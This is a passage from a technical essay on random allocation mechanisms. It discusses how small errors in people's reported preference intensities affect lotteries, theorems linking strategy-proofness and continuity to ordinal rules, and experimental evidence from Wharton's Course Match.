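The average loss to the person who makes the error is also the same under both rules, about 0.0002, but the effects are distributed differently. Under the cut-off rule, one error in 40 moves half a unit of probability and the others move none. Under the smooth formula, nearly every error moves a little probability, but never more than 0.025. If harm to others is proportional to the probability they lose, continuity does not reduce the total harm. It does prevent anyone from losing much because of one small error, which matters if the organiser has to justify the result to the person who lost.

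Cut-offs do have a practical advantage. With errors of at most 0.05, the rule can go wrong only for people who report θ between 0.45 and 0.55, and the organiser can ask those people to confirm which of the two lotteries they prefer. Under the smooth formula, the organiser would have to ask everyone.

The same calculation gives a larger figure for the pseudomarket. If persons 1 and 2 have middle values of 0.2 and the organiser chooses the equilibrium with the highest total, person 3's chance of b rises from 0 to 0.75 at θ = 0.2 and from 0.75 to 1 at θ = 0.5. The total rise is 1, so errors in her θ change her chance of b by 0.025 on average, twice as much as under the other two rules.

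### Rankings jump as well

Both examples from Ehlers and colleagues assume that the person ranks a over b over c and that the organiser knows this. The organiser cannot reuse either one unchanged for other rankings. Under the smooth formula, a person with θ = 0.2 gets (0.49, 0.10, 0.41). If the organiser applied the same formula to every ranking, this person could claim to rank b first and to value a almost as much. She would then get about (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), which is better for her under any numbers that fit her true ranking. A complete rule also has to handle errors that change a person's ranking, and the test should include them.

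Errors that leave the ranking unchanged do not affect an ordinal rule, but when two objects are nearly tied, a small error can reverse their ranking and change the allocation sharply. Suppose person 1 chooses first in a serial dictatorship and values b at 1 and a at 0.99. If she ranks a first by mistake, she loses 0.01, but person 2, who wants only a, loses everything. Under random serial dictatorship or the eating rule, with a third person who ranks c first, the same mistake lowers person 2's chance of a from 1 to 1/2.

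The pseudomarket would also cut person 2's chance of a to 1/2. If person 1 reports that a is better than b, she spends her whole budget on a, however small the difference she reports. The market clears at prices of 2, 0 and 0, and persons 1 and 2 each get half of a.

Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, show that an efficient rule cannot avoid every jump of this kind. Suppose person i values a slightly more than b, and person j values b slightly more than a. Efficiency requires that i gets a and j gets b, however small the differences are. If both people's preferences reverse, i must get b and j must get a. As the differences shrink to zero, both cases approach the same point, where both people are indifferent between a and b. The assignments stay opposite, so the rule cannot be continuous at that point. Heo and Manjunath therefore require continuity only within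 a ranking, which they interpret as requiring that small errors not have large effects on the allocation.

In their example the jump causes almost no welfare loss, because both people are nearly indifferent. If the rule must also be strategy-proof, there is a version of the example in which the loss is substantial. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both rank c last, and person 3 ranks it first.

1. Efficiency gives c to person 3, so persons 1 and 2 share a and b.
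2. When both prefer a, person 1's chance of it cannot depend on how strongly she prefers it. If some report gave her a higher chance, everyone in her position would submit that report. The same is true of person 2.
3. One of them, say person 1, therefore has at least a 1/2 chance of a whenever both prefer it.
4. If person 1 instead prefers b, even slightly, efficiency gives person 2 a for certain.

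So when person 1 is nearly indifferent and ranks a first by mistake, person 2's chance of getting a falls by at least 1/2, no matter how much she wants it. Asking people for numbers does not help, because step 2 rules out using them here.

A rule can smooth out near-ties if it gives up efficiency. In the truthful three-person rule of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, the first person's chances of her best, second and worst objects approach 1/2, 1/2 and 0 as θ approaches 1, so swapping her top two objects by mistake hardly changes her lottery. Near θ = 0 the chances are 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so swapping her bottom two makes little difference. But for values of θ below 1 she sometimes gets her worst object, even if another person would have traded her a better one for it. The second person in the order picks one of the two remaining objects, so a small misreport can still change which object that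 person gets.

Near-ties also make it possible to compare ordinal and cardinal rules on the same scale. Suppose people work out their rankings from numbers with the same errors of up to 0.05. In 2.5 percent of cases, the error pushes θ above 1 or below 0, and the person swaps two neighbouring objects. If all three people rank a over b over c, either swap moves 1/3 of the person's probability under random serial dictatorship. The average change is therefore about 0.008, compared with 0.0125 for the two truthful examples and 0.025 for the pseudomarket. If people could rank objects reliably but had trouble putting numbers on them, the ordinal figure would be zero and the others would stay the same.

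### Published studies of errors

The closest published test concerns dividing several objects between two people without a lottery. *Algorithmic Stability in Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods Among Two Agents* (Menon and Larson, 2020) starts with an example on Spliddit, a website that divides goods by maximising the product of people's total values. Persons A and B each divide 1,000 points among four goods. A's true values are 104, 273, 186 and 437, and B's are 162, 250, 240 and 348. A then reports 105, 271, 186 and 438, an error of at most two points per good.

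| Division | Product with A's true numbers | Product with A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A gets goods 2 and 4, B gets 1 and 3 | 285,420 | 285,018 |
| A gets good 4, B gets the rest | 284,924 | 285,576 |

The two products are so close that the errors reverse their order. A receives goods worth 437 points instead of 710, a loss of about 38 percent. The limit on losses does not protect A because the rule is not strategy-proof.

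Menon and Larson also construct a worst case for this rule and three other well-known ones, in which errors that add up to four points leave a person with a good worth one point instead of a good worth all the other points. They then ask whether a rule can be completely stable, meaning that a person's errors never change the value they receive as long as the errors preserve their ranking of the goods. Every ordinal rule is stable in this sense. But no stable rule can always be both fair and even roughly efficient, where fair means that nobody would envy the other person's bundle after some single good was removed from it.

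They compromise by scoring each bundle by its position in the person's ranking of all possible bundles instead of by its point total. The rule then ignores errors that leave the ranking of bundles unchanged, but still uses more information than a ranking of single goods provides. This is similar to a scale-free rule for lotteries.

Menon and Larson measure only what happens to the person who makes the error. That suits rules like Spliddit's, under which that person can lose a great deal. But any strategy-proof rule would do well on this measure, even the cut-off rule under which person 1's tiny error halved the value of person 3's lottery.

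*Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games* (2024) measures the change in the whole allocation per unit of change in the input, and calls a rule stable if this ratio has a low upper bound. The paper studies how groups can divide a joint payoff, so its results do not carry over directly to lotteries, but one is a useful comparison. If the division must leave no subgroup able to do better on its own, the bound can grow in proportion to the number of participants, so the paper turns to looser requirements. By the same measure, the ratio for the smooth formula is at most 1/2 when the input is θ and unbounded when the input is the raw numbers. For the cut-off rule, the ratio is unbounded in both cases.

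*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) simulates errors by all students at once in Course Match, a pseudomarket for whole course schedules that the Wharton business school uses. Each of 100 simulated students wants up to five of 25 courses and gives each course a value from 0 to 100. The simulation matches the size of the errors to a laboratory experiment, so students leave out about half of the values and report the rest with random errors that have a standard deviation of 23 points. The table shows the average value students get, as a percentage of what they would get if the rule knew their full preferences.

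| Rule and reports | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match, no errors | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Course Match, with errors | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Random serial dictatorship, with the same errors | 76.5 | 30.3 |

The average student lost almost 20 points under Course Match because of the errors. Course Match still did slightly better than random serial dictatorship, and much better for the worst-off student. The researchers ran random serial dictatorship only on the reports with errors, so the simulation does not show how much of Course Match's original advantage the errors removed.

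Soumalias and colleagues then multiplied all the error settings by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Results under Course Match got steadily worse as the errors grew. Averages over 100 students and 100 runs would look smooth even if individual students' schedules changed abruptly, so this does not show that the rule is free of jumps. The errors were also larger than in the test above. Half a standard deviation in this simulation is more than twice the error of 0.05 used in the calculations for three people.

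*Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms* (2017) applies small random changes to people's true values instead of their reports. In the worst case, the share of the largest possible total value that random serial dictatorship achieves shrinks to zero as the group grows. This no longer happens after random changes of a fixed size to the values between each person's best and worst. The worst case therefore depends on exact values, which weakens one argument for asking people to report numbers. The result does not cover cases where people's values stay the same and their reports are wrong.

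## Which requirements leave no room for reported numbers

An organiser who wants honest reports, and wants small errors in them to have only small effects, may be left with only ordinal rules. This depends on her other requirements and on how she measures the size of an error.

### What truthfulness implies on its own

When everyone else's reports are fixed, each report a person could make leads to some lottery, so the rule in effect offers her a list of lotteries. If the rule is strategy-proof, she gets her favorite lottery on the list by reporting honestly. Ehlers and colleagues study how the value of this lottery changes with her numbers.

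Under the cut-off rule at θ = 1/2, the list contains (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (0, 3/4, 1/4). With normalised numbers these are worth 1/4 + θ/4 and 3θ/4. Both values are linear in θ, and the best attainable value is the larger of the two, so it is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as θ rises. The slope is 1/4 below θ = 1/2 and 3/4 above it, and these are the person's chances of getting b. Under the smooth formula, the best attainable value is 1/2 + θ²/4. Its slope is θ/2, which is again the chance of b.

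The same holds for raw numbers. The best attainable value is a convex function of all of them, and its slope in each number is the chance of getting the corresponding object, so its gradient is the person's lottery. A convex function has a well-defined gradient everywhere except on a negligible set of points, such as the reports with θ exactly 1/2 under the cut-off rule.

Suppose she now doubles all her numbers.

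1. Doubling does not change how she ranks lotteries, so the lotteries she gets before and after are equally good for her. The best attainable value therefore doubles.
2. Raising one number by 0.02 after the doubling has twice the effect on this value that raising it by 0.01 had before.
3. Twice the effect over twice the distance is the same slope. The gradient has not changed, so neither has her lottery.

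The same holds for multiplying by any other positive constant or adding a constant to every number. Every strategy-proof rule is therefore scale-free almost everywhere with respect to a person's own lottery. The exceptions are reports at which two lotteries tie. The rule can break these ties in any way, even by the size of the raw numbers, as in one of the examples from Ehlers and colleagues.

With only two objects, truthfulness prevents an agent's reported numbers from affecting their own chances, except through the ranking. There is no middle value to report, and if one report gave a better chance of the preferred object, everyone with that ranking would submit it.

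The organiser can use the theorem to reject some rules quickly. Suppose each option in a vote wins with probability proportional to the total of the numbers people give it. If one voter gives two options 3 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 3, each option wins half the time. If the first voter multiplies her numbers by ten, her favourite wins with probability 31/44, or about 70 percent. Rescaling changes her lottery at almost every report, so the rule cannot be strategy-proof.

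### Two kinds of continuity

To remove the exceptions, Ehlers and colleagues require continuity, meaning that a small change in someone's raw numbers that leaves her ranking unchanged has only a small effect on her lottery. Every report with a tie has reports without ties arbitrarily close to it, and rescaling makes no difference at those. By continuity, rescaling makes no difference at the tie either, so a strategy-proof and continuous rule is scale-free everywhere. Such a rule need not be ordinal, because the smooth formula meets both requirements.

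Their second theorem is that every strategy-proof, uniformly continuous rule is ordinal, and the proof takes only a few lines. Uniform continuity requires a single error size that is harmless at every report, whereas ordinary continuity allows that size to depend on the report.

Suppose one person reports 1, 0.2 and 0 and another reports 1, 0.8 and 0. If both divide their numbers by 1,000, a scale-free rule doesn't change their lotteries, but the reports now differ by only 0.0006. Uniform continuity requires nearly equal lotteries for sufficiently close reports. A larger divisor brings the reports as close together as we like, so the two lotteries must be equal. The same argument works for any two sets of numbers with the same ranking.

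The result therefore depends entirely on reports close to zero, as Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge. They also show that capping the numbers from above makes no difference. If the organiser sets everyone's best object to 1 and worst to 0, nobody can shrink a report, so the first step of the proof is impossible.

Uniform continuity then requires no more than ordinary continuity, at least with three objects. The last section showed that under a strategy-proof rule, a person's chance of b can only rise with her θ, and her chances of a and c can only fall. A continuous function that moves in one direction and stays between 0 and 1 is uniformly continuous. The smooth formula therefore passes this version of the test, and it is still cardinal.

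Uniform continuity on raw numbers makes more sense when the numbers have units. Ehlers and colleagues mention people's travel times to a proposed public facility and managers' profits under different production plans. If reports are in minutes, a one-minute error is equally likely for someone with long journeys and someone with short ones. The organiser might want to give less weight to people who have only a minute or two at stake. Truthfulness prevents this, because those people could multiply their numbers by sixty. A rule that must be truthful and tolerate one-minute errors, whatever times people report, then has to ignore the numbers.

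For school places or rooms, where the numbers have no units, this is a weak reason to give up reported numbers. Ehlers and colleagues also cite Semin Kim's work on voting with normalised numbers, where honest reporting has to be best for each person only on average. Kim found that for every ordinal rule, some cardinal rule achieves a higher total utility.

### Several people

The results so far concern one person's own lottery. In a vote, this is enough, because everyone faces the same lottery. We can change the voters' numbers one person at a time, and a change that doesn't affect that person's lottery doesn't affect anyone else's.

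When each person gets an object of her own, the second step works only if the rule is non-bossy, so Ehlers and colleagues add that requirement. They need it only when a person changes her reported numbers but keeps the same ranking, so their requirement is weaker than the usual one.

The results also hold under Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires only that honesty be best for each person on average, given her beliefs about what others will report. The proof is the same, with each person's average lottery in place of her actual one. If her average lottery is continuous in her numbers, it ignores their scale, and if it is uniformly continuous, it depends only on her ranking. Non-bossiness is no longer needed, since the conclusion is only about her own average lottery. This also makes the conclusion weaker, because the actual assignment can still respond to her numbers as long as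 the responses cancel out across the reports she expects from others.

Ehlers and colleagues say that this holds for any beliefs, including beliefs that depend on the person's own numbers. But the condition in their 2016 working paper evaluates a person's lie using the beliefs of the person she pretends to be, when it should use her own. The argument is valid when beliefs do not depend on a person's own numbers.

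As an application, they show that people will not always be honest, even on average, under a rule that picks the option with the highest total utility. This assumes that people's beliefs do not depend on their own numbers and give every range of reports some probability. Although a person's average lottery is continuous, doubling her numbers makes her favourite more likely to win, so the rule depends on the scale of her numbers.

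### Efficiency instead of uniform continuity

Heo and Manjunath avoid the problem near zero by requiring only continuity within a ranking, which concerns normalised numbers. To compensate, they also require efficiency, which is not available in the single-person results. They prove that with three people and three objects, every rule that is ex ante efficient, strategy-proof, non-bossy and continuous within a ranking is ordinal.

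The smooth formula is truthful and continuous, but an efficient rule cannot use it for a person with θ = 0.2. The formula gives this person the lottery (0.49, 0.10, 0.41). Suppose the other two people have the same ranking and θ = 0.1. They hold 0.90 of b between them, so at least one holds 0.45 or more. That person could give the first person 0.10 of b in exchange for 0.015 of a and 0.085 of c, and each of them would gain 0.005.

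More generally, two people with the same ranking can both gain by trading whenever one holds some of both a and c, the other holds some b, and the first has the higher θ. If the second has the higher θ, no such trade benefits both. This is the case in the first pseudomarket outcome, where persons 1 and 2 (θ = 0.2) toss a coin for a and person 3 (θ = 0.8) gets b.

Heo and Manjunath's proof rules out this outcome too. The lotteries over a, b and c can be drawn as points in a triangle, with the corners representing receiving each object for certain. Person 1's coin toss is the midpoint of the side between a and c. Suppose her reported θ rises gradually from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other reports stay the same.

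1. Her lottery has to stay on the edge of the triangle. If she had some of all three objects while person 3 had some b, we could lower person 3's θ to hers without changing anyone's lottery. A slight rise in person 1's θ would then make a trade possible.
2. On the side between a and c, her lottery cannot move. Everyone who ranks a above c wants as much a as possible, so nobody would submit a report that gave her less.
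3. To get onto another side she would have to pass through a corner, at a for sure or c for sure. She cannot leave either one by changing θ. If she has a for sure and a new θ gave her anything else, she would go back to the old report. If she has c for sure and a new θ gave her anything else, she would have submitted the new one all along.
4. So she still has the coin toss when her θ reaches 0.8, and because the rule is non-bossy, person 3 still has b.
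5. Now raise her θ slightly above 0.8. By continuity, she still has a good amount of a and c, and person 3 still has a good amount of b. But she now has the higher θ, so they can trade, and the rule is not efficient.

Therefore, no rule with these four properties can give the trio the first pseudomarket outcome. The same reasoning excludes the second outcome, in which persons 1 and 2 each hold a positive share of every object.

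Two people who have the same ranking and hold some b between them must therefore each hold either only a and b or only b and c. Their numbers then cannot matter, because someone who holds only a and b would not give up any a for more b, and someone who holds only b and c would always want more b.

The remaining case is a person who holds all three objects. Heo and Manjunath show that the other two must then rank the objects differently from her and hold two objects each, one of them a and c and the other b and c. The reported numbers do not affect the chance of a for the person with a and c, so they do not affect it for the person with all three either. With her chance of a fixed, she would always want more b and less c, so her number has no effect. Changing the numbers one person at a time then completes the proof.

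The theorem also covers people who do not maximise expected utility. Heo and Manjunath allow any preferences over lotteries that respect stochastic dominance, as long as all expected-utility preferences are possible too. The rule gives the same lottery to every expected-utility maximiser with a given ranking, so the proof must still rule out a different lottery for someone with that ranking but other preferences.

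- If the fixed lottery dominated hers, she would claim to be an expected-utility maximiser.
- If it did not, some expected-utility maximiser with that ranking would prefer hers and claim to have her preferences.

Either way somebody gains by lying, so she must get the fixed lottery as well.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem first appeared in Alva, Heo and Manjunath (2024), *Efficiency in random allocation with ordinal rules*. If the rule must also be neutral, the only rules left for three people are the serial dictatorships described earlier, with at most one coin toss between neighbours in the order. For the trio, such a rule could give person 1 object a and let the other two toss for b, for values of 1, 0.1 and 0.4. It could also put person 3 last and let the other two toss for a, for values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.

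These outcomes are unequal, as Zhou's theorem requires. Heo and Manjunath's theorem therefore covers only rules that favour someone. An organiser who insists on equal treatment must give up truthfulness or efficiency, so the theorem gives her no reason to ignore reported numbers.

In their February 2025 paper, Heo and Manjunath leave open whether the theorem holds for more than three people, and they describe the proof as too involved to extend. Part of the answer follows from the three-person case. Suppose every additional person has an object of her own, which she ranks first and the original three rank below a, b and c. Efficiency gives each additional person her own object, and the rule for the original three is then a three-person rule with the same properties, so it has to ignore everyone's numbers at such reports. The open case is where four or more people compete for the same objects.

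In a footnote to their August 2025 paper, Heo and colleagues list neutrality among the theorem's requirements. But neither the 2024 nor the 2025 statement of the theorem includes it, and the 2025 proof never uses it. The theorem therefore still applies to an organiser who treats some objects specially, for instance by reserving one for a particular person.

### Dropping one requirement at a time

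For three of the theorem's four requirements, a simple rule shows that reported numbers can matter if that requirement is dropped.

If the rule need not be non-bossy, it can give person 1 her favourite object and then let person 2 choose before person 3 with probability equal to person 1's θ.

- It is strategy-proof for the same reason as the cut-off version in the first section.
- It is efficient. Person 1 would lose from any change, and persons 2 and 3 divide two objects, so if they want the same one, neither can gain unless the other loses.
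- It is continuous, because an error of 0.02 in person 1's θ moves 0.02 of probability between the other two.

In the trio's case, person 2 gets b with probability 0.2 and person 3 with probability 0.8. If person 1 reported 0.8, these chances would be reversed. This is a poor use of reported numbers, because how much person 1 likes b is irrelevant to who else should get it, and she has no reason to report her number carefully.

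If efficiency is not required, a rule can let person 1 choose any lottery in a disc around equal thirds, where the squared differences of the three probabilities from 1/3 sum to at most 0.14. None of these probabilities is negative. Persons 2 and 3 split what is left equally, whatever they report.

| Person 1's θ | Person 1 gets | Persons 2 and 3 each get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (19/30, 7/30, 4/30) | (11/60, 23/60, 26/60) |
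| 0.8 | (16/30, 13/30, 1/30) | (14/60, 17/60, 29/60) |

Each of person 1's lotteries is the best on the disc for her θ. With θ = 0.2, the first is worth 0.68 to her and the second 0.62, and with θ = 0.8 they are worth 0.82 and 0.88. The rule is strategy-proof because she picks from a fixed set and the others have no influence. It is non-bossy because her lottery determines the other two. It is continuous because a disc has no corners for the best point to jump between, so that point moves gradually along the rim as θ changes.

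The disc rule is very inefficient. If person 2 has θ = 0.2 and person 3 has θ = 0.8, person 2 could swap 0.10 of b with person 3 for 0.05 of a and 0.05 of c, and each would gain 0.03. The truthful three-person rule of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues uses the same freedom better. If the organiser fixes the order in advance instead of drawing it, that rule is strategy-proof, non-bossy and continuous within a ranking, and it responds to the first person's θ. Of the four requirements, it fails only efficiency.

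Without strategy-proofness, an example is easy to build. Person 1 again takes her favourite. If persons 2 and 3 both want the same one of the two remaining objects, person 2 gets it with probability equal to her reported θ, and person 3 gets it with the remaining probability. This rule is efficient and continuous for the same reasons as the first rule, and it is non-bossy because person 2's lottery determines person 3's. But person 2 would report a θ close to 1 to improve her chance of getting the object.

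Continuity is different because neither Heo and Manjunath nor Ehlers and colleagues give a cardinal rule that violates it but is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy. The theorem does not show that such a rule exists, so the other three requirements might be enough on their own to make a rule ordinal.

One natural attempt fails. Suppose person 1 chooses between two procedures:

- Person 2 picks first, and persons 1 and 3 toss a coin to decide who picks next.
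- Person 3 picks first, then person 1, then person 2.

Both procedures are efficient, and person 1's choice can depend on her θ. If person 2 ranks b first and the others rank a, b, c, the first procedure gives person 1 an even chance of a or c and the second gives her b, so she chooses the second when θ is above 1/2 and the first when it is below. Now suppose all three people rank a, b, c, and persons 1 and 2 have θ = 0.2. If person 2 is honest, the first procedure is worth 0.1 to person 1 and the second 0.2, so person 1 chooses the second and person 2 gets c. If person 2 reports b as her favorite, the first procedure is worth 0.5 to person 1, so person 1 chooses it and person 2 gets b. Person 2 gains by lying because her report changes what the procedures are worth to person 1.

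With a very large number of people, the pseudomarket comes close to being the missing example. Suppose there are many thousands of copies of the trio and of each object, with prices of 2, 1 and 0. In a market that large, as explained earlier, a person has almost nothing to gain by lying. She gets a coin toss between a and c if her θ is below 1/2, and b for sure if it is above. The rule is efficient and cardinal, but her lottery jumps at θ = 1/2. The jump does little harm because she is nearly indifferent between the two lotteries at that point, and the b she takes comes from thousands of people who each lose a tiny amount. It is therefore reasonable to require each person's own lottery to be continuous in a group of three, where one person's jump can ruin another's lottery, but this may be stricter than necessary in a large school system.

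### Groups that misreport together

The rule that lets person 1's θ decide the order of the others is also open to joint misreporting. Person 2 could ask person 1 to report 0.99, and person 1 would lose nothing by agreeing. A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses.

Pycia and Ünver prove that every group strategy-proof rule in discrete settings is ordinal. Their result covers voting and the allocation of objects, including cases where people want several objects or where only some outcomes are feasible. In a 2022 draft, they showed that group strategy-proofness in such settings is equivalent to strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together. The ordinality result therefore extends the first section's argument that a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule without randomness is ordinal.

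It does not extend to rules that assign lotteries to people with expected-utility preferences, as the disc rule shows. Persons 2 and 3 cannot affect the outcome, so any group that gained by misreporting would have to include person 1. Exactly one lottery on the disc is best for her, so any other outcome would be worse for her. The disc rule is therefore group strategy-proof even though it is cardinal.

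The theorem does apply indirectly to some lotteries. Suppose the organiser uses a random draw, independent of the reports, to choose a group strategy-proof rule that assigns sure objects. Every rule she might choose is ordinal, so the whole procedure is too. Random serial dictatorship works this way, with the draw determining the order. To use reported numbers without giving people a reason to lie, a rule has to let them choose between lotteries before the draw, as the disc rule and the smooth formula do.

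Pycia and Ünver (2024), in *Ordinal Simplicity and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, also show that strategy-proof rules are ordinal if they are simple to audit, meaning that people can easily check that the organiser followed the rule. The 2022 draft suggests why, since auditable rules in its sense are non-bossy, and a rule that is both strategy-proof and non-bossy is group strategy-proof. Under the bossy rule, for example, person 3 cannot tell from his own report and result whether the organiser gave him the right chance of choosing first, because that chance depends on a number that only person 1 and the organiser know.

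## Judging whether people can supply the numbers

Someone who ranks a over b over c may still be unable to give a useful middle value. She may not compare lotteries by expected utility, in which case no single θ describes her choices. She may have a definite θ but struggle to work it out or express it as a number. Or she may not know her θ yet, because it depends on things she still has to learn about the objects. Training and a better form can help someone who struggles to state her θ, but not someone who doesn't have one.

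Economists often treat these problems as one. Bogomolnaia and Moulin argued informally for rules that use only rankings, saying that people can rank objects fairly easily but find it harder to think about their preferences over lotteries. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, similarly say that real-life rules usually rely on rankings because preferences over lotteries are often difficult to obtain. Economists who doubt expected utility itself cite *The Handbook of Experimental Economics*, which John Kagel and Alvin Roth edited in 1995.

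### Choices that fit no single number

Experiments in which people violate independence go back to Maurice Allais in 1953, as Becker and colleagues note. In one case with imaginary money from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 version, 80 percent of 95 people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. But 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Under expected utility, dividing both chances by four should not change the choice, so at least 45 percent of these people contradicted the theory.

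If 4,000 is a, 3,000 is b and nothing is c, anyone who takes the sure sum must have a θ above 0.8, and anyone who takes the 20 percent chance of a must have a θ below 0.8. The number an organiser collects therefore depends on how she asks for it. If she asks what chance of a would be as good as b for sure, many of these people will give an answer above 0.8. A pseudomarket that uses this answer may buy them too much b when they are choosing between two uncertain lotteries.

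The pseudomarket can work without expected utility. Becker and colleagues prove that market-clearing prices exist whenever preferences are continuous and convex. Convex means, roughly, that if a person finds two lotteries at least as good as a third, they also find a mixture of the two at least as good as the third. Preferences need not even be transitive. With equal budgets, nobody envies anyone else's lottery, and no other assignment would make everybody better off. The assignment may not be fully efficient, but in their example this is because one person prefers b to a and a to c, yet finds b and c equally good.

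Without expected utility, θ no longer summarises how a person compares lotteries. People who violate independence still have intensities of preference, but the organiser would have to ask them for much more information to learn them.

People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next. *The Physics of Preference* (2023) therefore models preference as a probability of choosing each option, which changes gradually as one option improves. In one of its data sets, 81 people chose between an 80 percent chance of £40 and sure amounts from £16 to £36, and made each choice four times. If θ varies in this way, a single report is one draw from a range, and a rule with a cut-off inside that range could give the same person a different lottery on another day.

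### Carroll's theorem

Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, turns the informal argument for rankings into a theorem. In his model, the organiser has a list of lotteries she would accept for each combination of rankings, so her goal depends only on rankings. One such goal is ordinal efficiency together with equal treatment of people who share a ranking. Carroll asks whether the organiser might still need information about the intensity of people's preferences to give them a reason to be honest.

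One of his examples shows that she might. It has a single person, four outcomes and three possible rankings:

| The person's ranking | Lotteries the organiser accepts |
|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | 1/2 a and 1/2 d |
| b, c, a, d | 1/2 b and 1/2 c |
| a, b, c, d | either of these |

The organiser can reach her goal by letting the person choose between the two lotteries. Anyone with the ranking a, d, b, c will choose the lottery between a and d, and anyone with the ranking b, c, a, d will choose the one between b and c.

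A rule that asks only for rankings fails because it must give the same lottery to everyone who reports a, b, c, d. Suppose the lottery is an equal chance of a or d. A person who values a, b, c and d at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 gets an expected value of 0.5, but would get 0.85 from an equal chance of b or c, so she claims the ranking b, c, a, d. If the rule instead gives an equal chance of b or c, a person with the values 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 gets 0.15, and she can raise this to 0.5 by claiming the ranking a, d, b, c.

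Asking about intensities stops helping once people are unsure of their own. Suppose a parent knows that she prefers school a to b and b to c, but not by how much. Other parents have heard things about b that would change her estimate of those gaps, so her θ depends partly on what they know. Carroll requires honesty to be best for each person even once everyone's information is known, provided the others are honest. He also requires the rule to work however people's intensities depend on each other's information. Under these requirements, he proves that if some rule can reach the organiser's goal, so can a rule that asks only for rankings.

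The theorem assumes at least two people, none of whom is indifferent between any two outcomes, and a technical condition on the lists of acceptable lotteries. The proof for two people and three outcomes x, y and z goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose some information that only person 2 holds raises her utility for x very slightly and lowers her utility for y by the same amount. To keep her honest both with and without this information, the rule must not respond by lowering the chance of x minus the chance of y.
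2. Her information may also change person 1's numbers by any amount that preserves person 1's ranking. Carroll picks a change that leaves person 1 one tiny shift from x to y away from an entirely new set of numbers.
3. Information that only person 1 holds then reverses that tiny shift, and it may change person 2's numbers by any amount. Person 1 must also have a reason to be honest, so the chance of x minus the chance of y still cannot fall.
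4. Both people now have entirely new numbers, although each one's own information moved her own numbers only slightly. Carroll links several such moves into a chain. He arranges it so that tiny shifts from z to y, or from x to z, lead between the same two ends.
5. So none of the differences x − y, y − z and z − x in the chances can fall between the start and the end. They always add up to zero, so none can rise either, and the lottery must be the same at both ends.
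6. Carroll sets everyone's middle value close to 0 at the start and close to 1 at the end. At the start, honesty is best only if no lie noticeably raises a person's chance of her top outcome. At the end, it is best only if no lie noticeably raises her chance of getting one of her top two. The lotteries are the same at both ends, so the honest one stochastically dominates the others, up to an error that Carroll can make as small as he likes.

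The theorem holds even if the dependence between people is arbitrarily weak, so parents needn't have large effects on each other's tastes. However, it requires the rule to work for every possible pattern of dependence, which is a severe demand.

Lotteries over objects also fall outside this version, because an outcome is a complete assignment, and a person who cares only about her own object is indifferent between all assignments that give it to her. Carroll shows by example that the theorem can fail in such cases. If other people don't care which of two lotteries one person gets, they have no reason to distort information that helps to choose between the two lotteries.

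He recovers the result by also dropping the assumption that people maximise expected utility. The rule must now work for people who distort the probabilities of good and bad outcomes in the way a particular model describes, and honesty must be best for each person whatever they believe about the others. A rule that uses numbers can then achieve a goal based on rankings only if an ordinal rule can. An organiser therefore cannot avoid Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility by asking for numbers, unless she accepts a less robust rule.

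The theorem does not help an organiser who wants ex ante efficiency or high total utility. Those goals depend on how strongly people prefer some objects to others, and Carroll says that a planner with such a goal should ask about this.

### What happened at Wharton

Experiments can test whether people report how strongly they prefer things well enough for the reports to be useful. The most thorough answer comes from *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016), which tested the pseudomarket for course schedules that the Wharton business school later adopted as Course Match.

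In November 2011, 132 MBA students took part in eight sessions. Each session offered 25 courses with three to five seats each, and students used two allocation procedures. One was Wharton's existing auction, in which they bid for courses with 5,000 artificial points and could then trade. In the other, they assigned courses values from 1 to 100. The computer then gave students nearly equal budgets and bought each of them the best schedule within budget. Students could also say that two courses were worth more or less together than separately. They had ten minutes to enter their numbers, and a tool showed them the ten schedules that ranked highest under those numbers.

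Nobody knows a student's true preferences over schedules, so Budish and Kessler checked the numbers students reported against their choices between schedules. They showed each student up to 19 pairs of complete schedules and asked which schedule in each pair she preferred, assuming that this is much easier than putting numbers on courses. They counted a contradiction whenever the reported numbers ranked a pair the other way.

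- The numbers contradicted 15.6 percent of 1,661 choices, and three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction.
- Among the choices that students felt strongly about, the share fell to 7.9 percent.
- Most contradictions were small. In only 2.4 percent of all choices did the numbers favour the rejected schedule by more than 100 points, the most a student could give to one course.

Some pairs of schedules tested only how a student had ranked the courses. If one schedule has her first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices and another has her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth, her ranking is enough to show that the first is better, much as stochastic dominance does for lotteries. Other pairs depended on the size of her numbers, for example when one schedule had her top two courses and three poor ones and the other had five from the middle. Contradictions were 21 percentage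 points more common in these pairs, at about 32 percent against 11 percent. The schedules in such pairs are often closer in value, but the gap was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler controlled for the difference in reported value.

The choices used as the check also contain errors. Students compared the schedules they had received from the two procedures twice, in the first pair and again in the last, with left and right swapped. Of the 115 students whose two schedules differed, 17 changed their answer. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 8 percent. The reported numbers would then misorder only about 9 percent of pairs, and the rest of the contradictions would come from mistaken choices. These estimates are rough, because the repeated pair may have been harder or easier than the others.

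The same choices show how much the errors cost.

| | Judged by choices between schedules | Judged by reported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred their schedule from the new rule | 56 | 79 |
| Students who preferred their schedule from the auction | 42 | 35 |
| Students with less envy under the new rule | 40 | 35 |
| Students with less envy under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| Students with no envy under either | 65 | 93 |

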